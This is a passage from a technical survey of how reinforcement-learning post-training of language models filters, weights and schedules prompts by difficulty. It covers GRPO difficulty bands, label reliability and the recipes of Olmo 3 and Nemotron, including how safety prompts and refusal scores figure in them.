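Without a filter, a prompt the model solves 10% of the time gets about half the weight of one it solves 50% of the time. With the 30% to 70% band, it gets almost no weight, so the model's success rate on it has to rise into the band through training on other prompts.

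Because the success rate is estimated from only 16 answers, the filter keeps some prompts whose true rate is outside the band and rejects some whose true rate is inside it. A prompt with a true rate of 25% passes the 0.3 to 0.7 filter 37% of the time, since it needs only five correct answers to get in. The 0.4 to 0.6 filter accepts only prompts with seven, eight or nine correct answers, and it rejects a prompt with a true rate of exactly 50% about 45% of the time. The trainer would therefore discard nearly half of its rollouts even if every prompt in the pool had a true rate of 50%.

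### Measuring once, in stages or at every step

*Offline filtering* measures each prompt's difficulty once, before training. It is simple, and the developer can reuse the filtered pool in later runs, but the estimates can become outdated as training changes the model. *Learning Like Humans* (2025) calls this "Difficulty Shift" and reports that a difficulty ranking made with the base model became less accurate as training progressed. A prompt removed as too hard also stays out, even if the model can later solve it.

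*Staged filtering* measures difficulty again at intervals. *CurES* (2025) starts each stage with a small round of sampling to get preliminary estimates, trains for a fixed number of steps, then resets the estimates for the next stage. *Learning Like Humans* re-ranks only the next batch of prompts, on the grounds that a model changes gradually enough during post-training for this to keep the ranking up to date.

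*Online filtering* estimates each prompt's success rate at every step from the current model's answers. The estimates are never out of date, but the compute used to generate rejected groups is wasted. *SPEED-RL* (2025) reduces this waste by first sampling four to eight answers per prompt and completing the group only if the prompt qualifies. However, a small first sample is especially likely to reject very easy and very hard prompts that a full group would have kept. If qualifying takes at least one right and one wrong answer, a prompt with a 10% success rate has an 81% chance of qualifying with a full group of 16 answers, but only a 34% chance with four. For a prompt with a 50% success rate, the chance falls only from nearly 100% to 88%.

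Some methods predict a prompt's success rate instead of sampling answers to measure it. *Prompt Curriculum Learning for Efficient LLM Post-Training* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trains a value model alongside the main model and uses it to pick prompts with a success rate near 50%. This value model predicts only a prompt's difficulty, which is easier than predicting the value of every partial answer, as PPO's value model does. It found suitable prompts 12.1 times as fast as sampling did on MATH and 16.9 times as fast on DeepScaleR, both sets of mathematics problems. These figures cover only the selection step, so the speedup for a whole training run is smaller. Gao and colleagues report that the method either gave the best performance or reached a comparable level in much less time.

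Other predictors rely on a prompt's past results. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) points out that a separate record for each prompt is reliable only for prompts the trainer samples often, and uses a small model that shares information across prompts. *Kalman Meets Curriculum* (2026) treats each prompt's success rate p as changing over time and picks prompts by the expected value of p(1 − p). The estimate of p becomes more uncertain while a prompt goes unsampled. This raises the expected value for a prompt whose success rate was last near 0 or 1, so the sampler eventually returns to it.

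AdaRFT uses an explicit curriculum to schedule prompts by difficulty. As the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes it, the method scores every prompt's difficulty once with a reference model, then trains on the prompts closest to a target difficulty. The target rises when the current model's average reward is above a set level and falls when it is below. Because the scores stay fixed during training, the method works only as well as they match how difficult the prompts are for the model being trained.

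Ordering prompts from easy to hard is not reliably better than ordering them randomly. *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* (2026) compared an easy-to-hard order, a mixed schedule and a random order on three tasks. The easy-to-hard order did best on Sudoku (20.5% against 16.4% for random), the mixed schedule did best on synthetic arithmetic problems, and the random order did best on code (60.7% against 58.0% for easy-to-hard). Difficulty was measured by the number of blank cells, the number of reasoning steps and the pass rate of a GPT model. None of these is the success rate of the model being trained, which may partly explain the mixed results.

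### Online bands against plain GRPO

Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of online bands in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 1,107 worked solutions, then trained it with GRPO on 16 prompts per step, with 16 rollouts each. When a prompt fell outside the band, the trainer sampled others until the batch was full. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

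| Filter | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 26.3 |
| Offline, 0.2 to 0.8, rated by the initial model | 26.3 |
| Offline, 0.2 to 0.8, rated by a separate 7B model | 28.4 |
| Online, unanimous groups only | 27.3 |
| Online, 0.1 to 0.9 | 28.4 |
| Online, 0.2 to 0.8 | 29.8 |
| Online, 0.3 to 0.7 | 30.1 |
| Online, 0.4 to 0.6 | 29.9 |
| Online, one-sided bands | 23.8 to 25.9 |

The best online band beat plain GRPO by 3.8 points. Online filtering with a 0.2 to 0.8 band beat offline filtering with the same band by 3.5 points when the initial model had rated the prompts for the offline filter, but by only 1.4 points when the 7B model had. The prompts were easier for the 7B model than for the initial model and harder than for the finished model, so the 7B model's ratings may have suited the middle of the run better.

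Differences of a point or two in this table could be chance. One one-sided band removed only all-wrong groups and scored 24.9, and another removed only all-right groups and scored 24.2. Removing both kinds scored 27.3 (or 28.1, averaging the five listed scores). If only correctness were rewarded, neither kind of group would have a reward gradient, so it is hard to see why removing one kind should hurt when removing both helps. Advantages sum to zero in every group, whatever the band, which counts against Bae and colleagues' suggestion that balanced bands keep penalties and reinforcement in balance. Their reward also included points for format and for not mixing languages, so a group whose answers were all right or all wrong could still have had nonzero advantages. The pattern may be due partly to these extra rewards and partly to noise.

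The gain from the 0.3 to 0.7 band looks more reliable. Without AIME, where a single problem is worth 3.3 points, the average over the other four benchmarks still rises by about as much. A 7-billion-parameter model also improved, from 39.6 without a filter to 41.8 with this band. Removing only unanimous groups raised its score to 39.9, so nearly all of its gain came from narrowing the band.

The gain was uneven across difficulty levels. On MATH500, the 0.3 to 0.7 band raised the 3B model's accuracy by about eight points on both level 3 and level 4. On level 5, the hardest, accuracy rose from 30.6% to 32.1%, a gain of two correct answers.

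With the 0.4 to 0.6 band, the model passed plain GRPO's best validation score in less than half as many updates and reached the highest validation score of all. But Bae and colleagues found that filling each batch took so many extra rollouts that training could take longer overall. The 0.3 to 0.7 band did just as well on the benchmarks, so the narrower one was not worth the extra time.

Bae and colleagues also offer a proof that prompts near 50% are the most useful. They take the distance between the initial model and the best model under a KL penalty of weight β as a measure of how much there is to learn, and show that this distance is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²). The proof assumes that β is much larger than 1, while DeepSeekMath set it to 0.04. Their exact expression for the distance is

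$$\log\left(1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta}\right) - \frac{p}{\beta}$$

At β = 0.04, this equals 20.2 for a prompt with a 10% pass rate, 11.8 at 50% and 2.4 at 90%. By this measure, the model has the most to learn from hard prompts, so the argument for favoring prompts of medium difficulty has to come from the experiments.

### Scores and weights in place of a band

A trainer can also rank prompts by a graded score. Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Learning-Zone Energy*, score each prompt at every step as

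$$E = (1 - p_0)\cdot 4p(1-p)\cdot(1 + 0.3\,m)$$

Here p₀ is the success rate before training, p is the current estimate, and m is p minus a running average of earlier estimates. The middle factor peaks when p is 50%. The other two favor prompts that started out hard and whose success rate is rising. A prompt whose success rate has risen from 10% to 50% scores at least 0.9, while one that has fallen from 90% to 50% scores at most 0.1, so the method gives little weight to skills that the model is losing.

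The trainer then updates the model on the top 40% of prompts, so the score affects training through a cutoff. That cutoff may be much less strict than it sounds, because the method adds random noise to the scores before ranking them. Cui and colleagues call the noise small, but the distribution they specify has a standard deviation of 1.28, which is larger than the difference between the best scores and zero. If half the prompts scored 0.9 and half scored 0, the trainer would keep about 53% of the high scorers and 27% of the others.

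Their comparison on the MATH dataset averages accuracy over three benchmarks and takes each run's best score during training.

| Selection | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6 | 47.5 |
| Random 40% of prompts | 31.5 | 46.7 |
| Offline removal of all-right and all-wrong prompts | 35.3 | 46.6 |
| Permanent removal during training | 29.4 | 42.5 |
| Learning-Zone Energy | 37.9 | 50.0 |

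Offline filtering helped the smaller model and slightly hurt the larger one. The method that permanently removed prompts as soon as their groups became unanimous did worst, which fits Kim and colleagues' finding that a model often fails prompts it once solved in every attempt. That method's update rule also differs from GRPO's, so the removal may not be the only cause. Learning-Zone Energy reduced the estimated training compute by 36%. The saving came from the updates, because the trainer still sampled answers to every active prompt to score it. An optional step also saves rollouts by skipping prompts that the model has fully solved in two consecutive passes and rechecking some of them later.

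Both approaches concentrate training on prompts with a success rate near 50%. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) aim instead to put more weight on prompts that stay hard. They sort prompts into ten bins by a running estimate of pass@8 (at least one success in eight answers). A prompt changes bins only when its estimate crosses the boundary by a set margin, which keeps sampling noise from moving it back and forth. The trainer computes a weight for each bin from the recent average loss of its prompts, then multiplies those prompts' advantages by that weight.

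The extra weight went mostly to bins with a pass@8 between 60% and 90%, or a success rate of roughly 11% to 25% for a single answer. Multiplying advantages cannot help the hardest prompts, whose groups are nearly always all wrong. It is also unclear how the method detects difficulty. A prompt's loss is defined as its negated average advantage plus the KL penalty. GRPO's advantages average zero in every group, so before the model updates on a batch, the losses of easy and hard bins differ only in the KL term.

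Pass@8 rose at all three model sizes tested, from 50.7% to 55.7% at 1.7 billion parameters, from 56.3% to 63.7% at 4 billion, and from 62.0% to 67.6% at 8 billion. In a smaller experiment on MATH, accuracy on the worst-performing group of problems rose from 33.9% to 39.6%. Panaganti and colleagues also tested a version that leaves the weights unchanged and moves rollouts from easy bins to uncertain ones, keeping the average at four per prompt. It did about as well, with pass@8 between 56.1% and 67.8%.

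These studies favor prompts from different parts of the difficulty range, and each reports an improvement over plain GRPO. They use different models, group sizes and benchmarks, and two report the best checkpoint of each run. Together they suggest that treating all prompts alike wastes some training for small mathematics models, but they can't establish the best success rate to aim for.

### How often two labellings agree

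Every method that acts on measured success rates is subject to sampling error. With eight attempts, a prompt with a true success rate of 5% has a measured rate of 0% about 66% of the time (0.95⁸) and at least 12.5% the rest of the time.

*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* calculates how this affects a whole list of hard prompts. The experiments used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, and 1,023 problems from MATH, and called a prompt hard if its estimated success rate was at most 10%. Labeling the prompts twice, with fresh answers from the same model each time, produces two different lists of hard prompts. The *Jaccard overlap* measures their agreement as the number of prompts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The table shows the predicted overlap next to the chance that a single prompt is labeled hard.

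| Rollouts per prompt | Correct answers allowed | True rate 5% | True rate 10% | True rate 20% | Predicted overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 66% | 43% | 17% | 0.63 |
| 16 | 1 | 81% | 51% | 14% | 0.73 |
| 40 | 4 | 95% | 63% | 8% | 0.81 |

Two lists of 100 prompts share about 77 prompts at an overlap of 0.63 and about 84 at 0.73. By extrapolation from data with 128 rollouts per prompt, an overlap of 0.90 (about 95 shared prompts) would need 242 rollouts per prompt, and 0.95 would need more than 2,000.

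The predictions come from a statistical model that estimates how the true success rates are distributed and then calculates how often the labels would change. For 40 and 64 rollouts, the predictions recorded before data collection were 0.81 and 0.84, close to the measured values of 0.85 and 0.87. The required number of rollouts depends on how many prompts lie close to the threshold, so a developer using another model or dataset has to redo the calculation.

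More rollouts don't always help, because the number of correct answers must be a whole number. A 10% threshold allows one correct answer in ten rollouts and still only one in 19, so the real cutoff with 19 is about 5%. The predicted overlap is 0.74 with ten rollouts and only 0.72 with 19. It is better to choose a number of rollouts that makes the threshold equal to a whole number of correct answers.

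Sampling alone accounts for about four fifths of the disagreement between labellings from separate training runs. With 32 rollouts per prompt, two labellings of the same model had an overlap of 0.80, and labellings of separately trained models had an overlap of 0.75, so the disagreement was 0.20 and 0.25 respectively.

Labelling a prompt hard only when several separate estimates agree makes the list of hard prompts shorter but not more accurate. With 128 rollouts per prompt, estimating the success rate from all of them gave an overlap of 0.88. Splitting the rollouts into four blocks of 32, and labelling a prompt hard only if it counted as hard in every block, gave 0.79. A developer with several rounds of answers should therefore add up the counts from all rounds before applying the threshold.

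The label "never solved" is especially unreliable. To find prompts that a model can't learn from, an earlier study used a rule that excluded any prompt that had earned no reward in at least one training run. Applied to five runs, the rule excluded 218 prompts, but the model solved 116 of them at least once in a separate evaluation with 128 attempts per prompt. A run sampled each prompt about 54 times on average, and a prompt with a steady 1% success rate has a 58% chance of failing 54 times in a row.

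Labelling prompts accurately can take about as many rollouts as training. Labelling the 14,100 prompts that Panaganti and colleagues trained on, with 40 rollouts each, would take 564,000 rollouts, while Wan and colleagues' entire GRPO run used 677,000. Stopping once a prompt's label is clear, and sampling only borderline prompts further, reduces the total. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, a rule of this kind used between 8 and 64 rollouts per prompt and averaged 20, compared with a fixed 32. Its labels disagreed with a much deeper evaluation 4.9% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the fixed 32.

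### What unreliable labels did to training

Unreliable labels don't necessarily produce a worse model. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* tests this by removing either a narrow or a wide version of the hard set before training. The narrow version contains the 218 prompts that all five earlier runs flagged as hard, and the wide version contains the 404 that at least one run flagged. For comparison, other runs removed the same numbers of prompts at random. "Usable signal" is the expected number of mixed groups in one pass through the prompts. Each row averages five training runs.

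| Prompts removed | Usable signal removed | Accuracy, 500 problems | Accuracy, 2,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 31.4% | 45.1% |
| 218 flagged by every run | 5.0% | 31.2% | 45.0% |
| 218 at random | 21.8% | 31.2% | 44.7% |
| 404 flagged by any run | 27.6% | 31.0% | 45.0% |
| 404 at random | 39.9% | 30.8% | 44.5% |

One hard set removes more than five times as much signal as the other, but the resulting models scored only 0.25 points apart on the smaller test and 0.01 on the larger one. This doesn't show that the filters are equivalent, because the smaller test was designed to detect differences of about 0.9 points and could easily have missed a real effect of half a point. The only clear loss came from removing 404 prompts at random, which lowered scores by about 0.6 points on both tests.

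The narrow filter removed so little signal because 83% of the prompts it dropped had a measured success rate of zero. The trainer already replaced unanimous groups, so it would have discarded nearly all the groups from those prompts, and removing the prompts in advance mostly saved rollouts. No filtered run scored higher than training on all the prompts. For a developer who already uses dynamic sampling, the main benefit of filtering out the hardest prompts beforehand may therefore be saving compute.

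## What open post-training reports did and disclosed

Developers rarely publish how much each prompt changed their model, but a reader can estimate it from the prompt pool, difficulty filter, group size, scaling rule and number of training steps. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives all of these for a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, developed mainly at the Allen Institute for AI. Newer reports cover stronger models, but Olmo 3 is a good one to work through because its developers also released the prompts and training code.

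### Which prompts Olmo 3 trained on

The family includes Think models, which reason at length before answering, and Instruct models, which answer directly. Both go through supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning prompts cover four domains.

| Domain | Think prompts | Instruct prompts | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
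| Precise instruction following | 30,186 | 38,000 | 1 if the answer meets every constraint, otherwise 0 |
| Mathematics | 30,186 | 64,000 | 1 if the answer matches the reference, otherwise 0 |
| Code | 23,110 | 20,000 | Share of tests passed, or 1 only if all pass |
| General chat | 21,387 | 49,950 | A judge model's score between 0 and 1 |
| Total | 104,869 | 171,950 | |

The developers filtered the Think pool by difficulty before training the 7B model. They sampled eight answers to each prompt from the checkpoint where reinforcement learning would start, and removed prompts with six or more correct answers (a pass rate above 62.5%). They set no lower limit, so prompts with no correct answers stayed in, but they halved the number of prompts from eight mathematics and logic subtasks on which the model did especially poorly.

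The developers were short of time and compute, so they reused the prompt pool filtered for the 7B model to train the 32B Think model. The 32B model's prompts were therefore filtered by what a smaller model could solve. For the Instruct models, the developers skipped this filter and chose easier mathematics and code datasets.

One third of the Think chat prompts came from Tülu 3, an earlier post-training dataset, and went through another filter. The developers sampled eight answers per prompt from a fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B model and measured how closely their wording matched a reference answer. They removed prompts whose average overlap score was below 0.1 or above 0.8. For these prompts, "difficulty" partly means how predictable the reference answer's wording is.

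### Turning the recipe into weights

Every Olmo 3 run whose settings the developers list used groups of eight answers. The trainer subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. It discards groups in which all rewards are equal, because they produce no gradient, and refills the batch by *active sampling*. The machines that generate answers run continuously, and the trainer takes finished groups from a queue and sends out new prompts until the batch is full. DAPO's original method of filling the batch instead generated three times as many groups as it needed.

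For right-or-wrong rewards, these rules are enough to calculate how strongly a prompt counts when training starts. In the table, the chance of passing the filter is the probability that at most five of eight answers are correct. The push is the average factor multiplying the prompt's contrast, relative to that of a prompt with a 50% success rate.

| True success rate | Chance of passing the filter | Push without the filter | Push with the filter |
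|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 10% | 100% | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| 25% | over 99% | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 50% | 86% | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 32% | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 4% | 0.36 | 0.02 |

The column without the filter applies to the Instruct models, where a prompt with a 25% pass rate counts as much as one with a 75% pass rate. For the 7B Think model, the filter makes the 25% prompt count about three times as much as the 75% prompt, and the pass rate with the most weight moves from 50% to roughly 40%. Training therefore initially favors hard prompts, even though the scaling rule treats easy and hard prompts alike.

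The hardest prompts still have little influence despite that tilt. A prompt with a 5% success rate has less than a quarter of the influence of one at 50%, and most of its groups are never used in an update. For a recipe that also discards unanimous groups, *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) calculates that even at a true success rate of 12.5%, only 65.6% of groups of eight contain both successes and failures.

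The tilt can also fade during training. The developers applied the filter only once, so a prompt that the model initially solves 25% of the time stays in the pool even after its success rate passes 62.5%.

In the simulation by Bay and Yearick described earlier, leaving out the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards slowed learning on hard prompts. After 150 steps, the average success rate on the initially hardest quarter of prompts was 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. Part of this gap comes from larger updates. The standard deviation is never above 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles every advantage, which raises the effective learning rate.

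The Olmo 3 report is ambiguous about whether answer length also affects a prompt's weight. In the text, the loss is divided by the number of tokens in the whole batch, but in the formula it is divided by the number of tokens in a single prompt's group. Only the rule in the text gives more weight to prompts with longer answers. The released code should show which rule the trainer used.

### How much of the pool the model used

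Multiplying the number of steps by the number of prompts per step gives the number of groups that entered an update.

| Model | Steps | Prompts per step | Groups used | Groups per prompt in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Think | 1,400 | 64 | 89,600 | 0.85 |
| 32B Think | 750 | 128 | 96,000 | 0.92 |
| 32B Think, extended run (Olmo 3.1) | 2,300 | 128 | 294,400 | 2.8 |
| 7B Instruct | 450 | 64 | 28,800 | 0.17 |

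At least 83% of the 7B Instruct pool therefore never contributed to a reward update, assuming that each step uses one batch. The model may have generated answers to some of those prompts, but the trainer would have discarded those groups because every answer in a group received the same reward. A dataset table for this model lists the whole pool, including the prompts that never contributed.

The mix of domains in the updates can also differ from the mix in the pool. The trainer discards groups in which all eight answers get the same score, which probably happens less often with a judge's graded scores than with rewards of 1 and 0, so it would discard fewer chat groups. If 5% of chat groups and 40% of other groups had identical scores, chat would rise from 20% of the Think pool to 29% of the groups in the updates. Chat wouldn't necessarily have 29% of the influence, because the advantages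 aren't divided by the standard deviation and so stay small when the judge's scores are close.

### Safety prompts in Olmo 3

The 7B Think model's supervised data includes 89,642 prompts from three safety datasets, about 4% of the total. The same datasets supply 11,881 of the 200,000 prompts in the preference data, or about 6%. The developers list none of the three for the reinforcement learning stage that follows.

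Safety prompts may still have entered that stage through general chat data. Ettinger and colleagues took their safety prompts for supervised training from the Tülu 3 collection, and their chat prompts for reinforcement learning also draw on it. They manually checked the chat data to remove mathematics and code prompts, but do not say whether they removed safety prompts. If a harmful request stayed in with a refusal as its reference answer, the judge would probably score refusals highly. Searching the released dataset would show how many such prompts it contains.

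The developers' safety score, where higher is better, averages six benchmarks. Most test whether the model refuses harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks, and two also penalize refusing harmless requests.

| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Think | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| 32B Think | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 |
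| 32B Think, extended run | 64.8 | 65.3 | 83.6 |
| 7B Instruct | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| 32B Instruct | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

The 7B Think model gained 3.0 points during reinforcement learning, more than the 1.9 points it gained during preference tuning, which did include dedicated safety data. The scores can't isolate the effect of prompt weighting, because reinforcement learning also brought new prompts, new rewards and much more training on the model's own answers. To measure that effect, the developers would have to repeat the run and change only the weighting rule. Each 7B score is the average of three evaluation runs, which reduces measurement noise but doesn't show how much a second training run would differ.

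The other models' results weaken the weighting explanation. The 7B Instruct model was also trained without the division and with unanimous groups removed, but its score fell by 2.3 points. Its training skipped the difficulty filter and used a different mix of prompts. The model also gave much shorter answers and started from a far higher score. Any of these differences could have affected the result.

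The extended 32B run raised the score by 14.8 points, far more than any other reinforcement-learning stage changed it. The run continued training on the same pool from 750 to 2,300 steps. Refusals on WildJailbreak's harmful requests rose from 25.6% to 71.7%, while the share of its harmless requests that the model answered fell from 99.7% to 92.3%. Safety prompts hidden in the chat data or a judge that prefers cautious answers could explain these changes. The weighting rules stayed the same throughout, but the weights they produced would have changed with the model's success rates.

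### More recent recipes

Much of the newer material covers NVIDIA's Nemotron models. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes two models, one with 120 billion parameters and one with 30 billion. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cover earlier models in the series. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes further training of the larger 3.5 model on five separate sets of tasks.

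The other two sources are smaller in scale. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) presents a looped model, which can run its input through the same layers a varying number of times. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, train small models to call external programs.

The table lists the newest first. A dash marks a setting left open here, which the developers may have documented elsewhere.

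| Recipe | Rollouts per prompt | Division by group's σ | Unanimous groups | Difficulty rule and the model that measured it | Domains | Safety prompts in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dory1.0-4B*, November 2026 | 16 | — | — | Lower pass rate makes more loops likelier; measured before training | 23 environments | Yes |
| *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, November 2026 | — | No | — | — | Software, constraints, tool use, charts and documents, in separate runs | — |
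| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, October 2026 | 16 | Defers to the Nemotron 3 Ultra report | Defers to the Nemotron 3 Ultra report | Measured before training; no general cutoff given | Broad mix, then specialists | Names safety data only for supervised training |
| Liu and colleagues, tool calling, 2026 | — | Yes | Skips prompts that the model recently solved every time | Removes very easy and very hard prompts; measured with the model itself | Tool calling | None listed |
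| *Nemotron 3 Super*, April 2026 | — | — | — | — | 21 environments | Yes, two environments |
| *Nemotron 3 Nano*, December 2025 | — | — | — | Removes prompts solved every time, then orders the rest from easy to hard; supervised checkpoint | Fixed ratio in each batch | — |
| *Olmo 3* 7B Think, 2025 | 8 | No | Discards and refills | Removes pass rates above 62.5%; starting checkpoint | Four | None listed, possible in chat |
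| *Olmo 3* 32B Think, 2025 | 8 | No | Discards and refills | Reuses the pool filtered for the 7B model | Four | None listed, possible in chat |
| *Olmo 3* 7B Instruct, 2025 | 8 | No | Discards and refills | No general filter | Four | None listed, possible in chat |

Among older models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero used groups of 16 with the division, and Magistral used the minibatch's standard deviation instead.

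### Removing easy prompts and keeping hard ones

Olmo 3 Think and Nemotron 3 Nano were both trained on prompts filtered to remove easy ones, with no matching cutoff for hard ones. NVIDIA removed only prompts that the supervised checkpoint solved every time, a much looser rule than Olmo's 62.5% cutoff. The Olmo developers also used the looser rule for the mathematics prompts of RL-Zero, a version trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. With eight samples, a prompt with a true success rate of 90% has a 57% chance of surviving the looser rule, compared with 4% under Olmo's cutoff.

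Olmo 3's filters differ from the symmetric bands that worked best for Bae and colleagues, who found that one-sided online bands did worse than no filter. That result counts less against Olmo 3 than it appears to, because active sampling also removes all-wrong groups and the one-time filter leaves hard prompts available in case the model improves.

Even when prompts are filtered before training, most groups may carry no learning signal. In the tool-calling study, processing that included a difficulty filter cut the single-turn data from 63,000 examples to 2,300, yet only about 20% of prompts produced varied rewards during training. For most of the run, when the model solved a prompt in every rollout of one pass, it did so again on the next pass more than 80% of the time. To save rollouts, the researchers therefore skip such prompts for a pass or two before trying them again.

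They also save compute by updating only on rollouts chosen to make the rewards vary as much as possible. If the trainer then recalculates the advantages, this selection also gives hard prompts more weight, as AERO's trimming does.

### Explicit curricula

For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA added an explicit schedule to the implicit curriculum. The developers gave each domain a bell-shaped target distribution of pass rates and shifted the distribution from easy prompts toward hard ones during training. When progress stalled, they remeasured all the pass rates with the best checkpoint so far and built a new schedule.

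A hard prompt then appears mostly after the model has trained on easier ones. If its success rate has risen from 2% to 15% by that point, the chance of a mixed group of 16 has risen from 28% to 93%, and the prompt may be only moderately hard for the current model. A chart of original pass rates by training step therefore doesn't show how hard the prompts were for the model when it trained on them.

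The Dory1.0-4B trainer uses a prompt's measured pass rate to set how much computation the prompt gets. It tends to send easy prompts to workers that run the model with fewer loops and hard prompts to workers that run it with more. If extra loops raise the success rate, this moves the pass rates of both kinds of prompt toward the middle, where groups more often contain both successes and failures. Training also oversamples some environments, which raises the weight of every prompt in them regardless of difficulty.

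### Settings that filter by difficulty without saying so

Some infrastructure settings can also remove hard prompts. In large training systems, the model generates answers while the trainer is updating it, so a slow group may come from a version several updates old. All five runs in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* limit this age. In the runs on constraints and charts, the trainer drops groups that arrive too late. The other three use softer limits or pause new groups until the slow one finishes.

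Slow groups are likely to contain long answers, and hard prompts tend to get longer answers. Dropping late groups may therefore remove hard prompts, even those with mixed rewards, more often than easy ones. The effect could be small, since the age limit is three versions in one run and eight in the other. A developer can check for it by comparing the success rates of dropped and accepted groups.

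Small changes to the reward can give weight to prompts that the model has already mastered. NVIDIA trained a video reasoning specialist using GRPO with groups of 16, and slightly reduced the reward for long correct answers. A correct answer keeps its full reward with up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning, and the reward falls gradually to 95% at 4,096 tokens. Sixteen correct answers can therefore receive different rewards if some are long. If eight receive 1 and eight receive 0.95, the advantages are ±0.025 without GRPO's usual division by the group's standard deviation, and ±1 with it. With the division, the trainer makes a full-sized update toward shorter answers on a problem that the model always solves.

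The same specialist model had another rule that bypassed the group comparison. If an answer's reasoning section was malformed, the trainer set its advantage to −5, so the usual formulas describe only the well-formed answers. This penalty outweighed any advantage an answer could get for correctness, because a group of 16 can produce an advantage of at most √15, or about 3.9, even after division by the group's standard deviation.

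### Domain mix and the route to the released model

*NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that NVIDIA trained the family on all its tasks at once, whereas it had trained earlier models on different tasks in separate stages. Mixing domains makes the balance between them matter more. The fixed ratios for Nemotron 3 Nano keep the sampler from drifting toward one domain, but they control the mix of domains in the updates only if the trainer meets them after removing unanimous groups.

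Later specialist training can sharply change the mix of domains. For the reasoning specialist behind Nemotron 3.5 Super, each batch of 256 prompts was 90% science, 5% mathematics and 5% competitive coding. NVIDIA chose the checkpoint after 80 updates, which used about 18,400 science prompts and about 1,000 each from mathematics and coding. Describing this stage only as training on "science, mathematics and code" would be misleading because science made up so much of the data.

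The released Super model was then trained by distillation from several specialists. It generated one answer to each prompt, and a specialist scored each token by how much more or less probable the token was under the specialist than under the Super model. This update uses no group or verifier, so a prompt that the model always gets wrong can still change it if the two models assign different probabilities to the answer's tokens. Group-relative weights shaped the starting model and the specialists, but in this final stage a prompt's weight depended on those differences in probability instead of its success rate. The smaller Lightning model was trained without this stage.

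Safety is one of the clearest differences between the recipes. For Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA used two safety environments in reinforcement learning, one to reduce unnecessary refusals and one to resist jailbreaks. The developers repeatedly attacked an early supervised checkpoint and kept the modified prompts that often succeeded. This filters for difficulty by selecting prompts on which that checkpoint rarely gave a safe answer. The prompts may have been easier or harder for the later checkpoint that entered reinforcement learning. Dory1.0-4B also has safety among its 23 training environments. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA describes new supervised safety data on dangerous materials and demographic bias, but lists no safety environment among the additions to reinforcement learning.

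### Which choices the developers tested

The Olmo 3 developers tested active sampling on RL-Zero's math prompts. It kept every batch full of groups that produced a gradient and greatly reduced the variance of the loss. The lower variance supports their claim that active sampling stabilizes training, but doesn't by itself show that the model becomes more accurate.

Ettinger and colleagues also varied which checkpoint they used to measure difficulty. They ran training twice from the supervised 7B model, once on prompts filtered by its own pass rates and once on prompts filtered by the preference-tuned model's pass rates, and got similar results. They infer that the supervised model had little left to learn from the additional prompts that the preference-tuned model solved. This suggests that exactly where an upper cutoff is set may not matter much, although the two checkpoints were closely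 related and the test doesn't cover filters for hard prompts.

They found larger differences when they varied the domain mix. Training on a single domain produced higher rewards in that domain than training on the mixture, but not better benchmark results. When they trained only on instruction following, scores on that skill rose but chat scores fell. The mixed run improved instruction following without lowering chat scores, which they attribute to the judge's reward for well-formed answers.

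NVIDIA compared Nemotron 3 Nano's curriculum with random sampling at the same domain ratios, and reports that the curriculum produced stable learning across domains. The Dory1.0-4B developers also ran reinforcement learning with and without their loop curriculum. Both comparisons started from earlier checkpoints than the final models did.

The most direct test of the division by a released model's developer is the Magistral comparison described earlier, which found no significant difference. The Olmo 3 developers omitted the division because of the difficulty bias that Liu and colleagues had described, and did not publish a run that included it. None of these comparisons measures how changing the weight of prompts by difficulty affects safety.

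## Checking what the model learns from its hardest prompts

The filters used for Olmo 3 Think and Nemotron 3 Nano had no lower limit on solve rate, so they kept prompts that the model almost never solved. Keeping these prompts makes sense only if the model gets better at them and what it learns is useful elsewhere.

### How slowly the hardest prompts improve

In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) followed math problems that a model initially solved less than 10% of the time. They called a problem unlearnable if it earned at least one reward during training but still had a success rate below 10% at the end. To reduce noise, they counted a problem as learnable or unlearnable only if three separate training runs agreed. The table gives shares of the initially hard problems.

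| Share of hard problems | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learnable | 25.6% | 14.2% | 31.6% |
| Unlearnable | 30.2% | 16.7% | 21.9% |
| No reward in at least one run | 23.5% | 47.2% | 37.7% |

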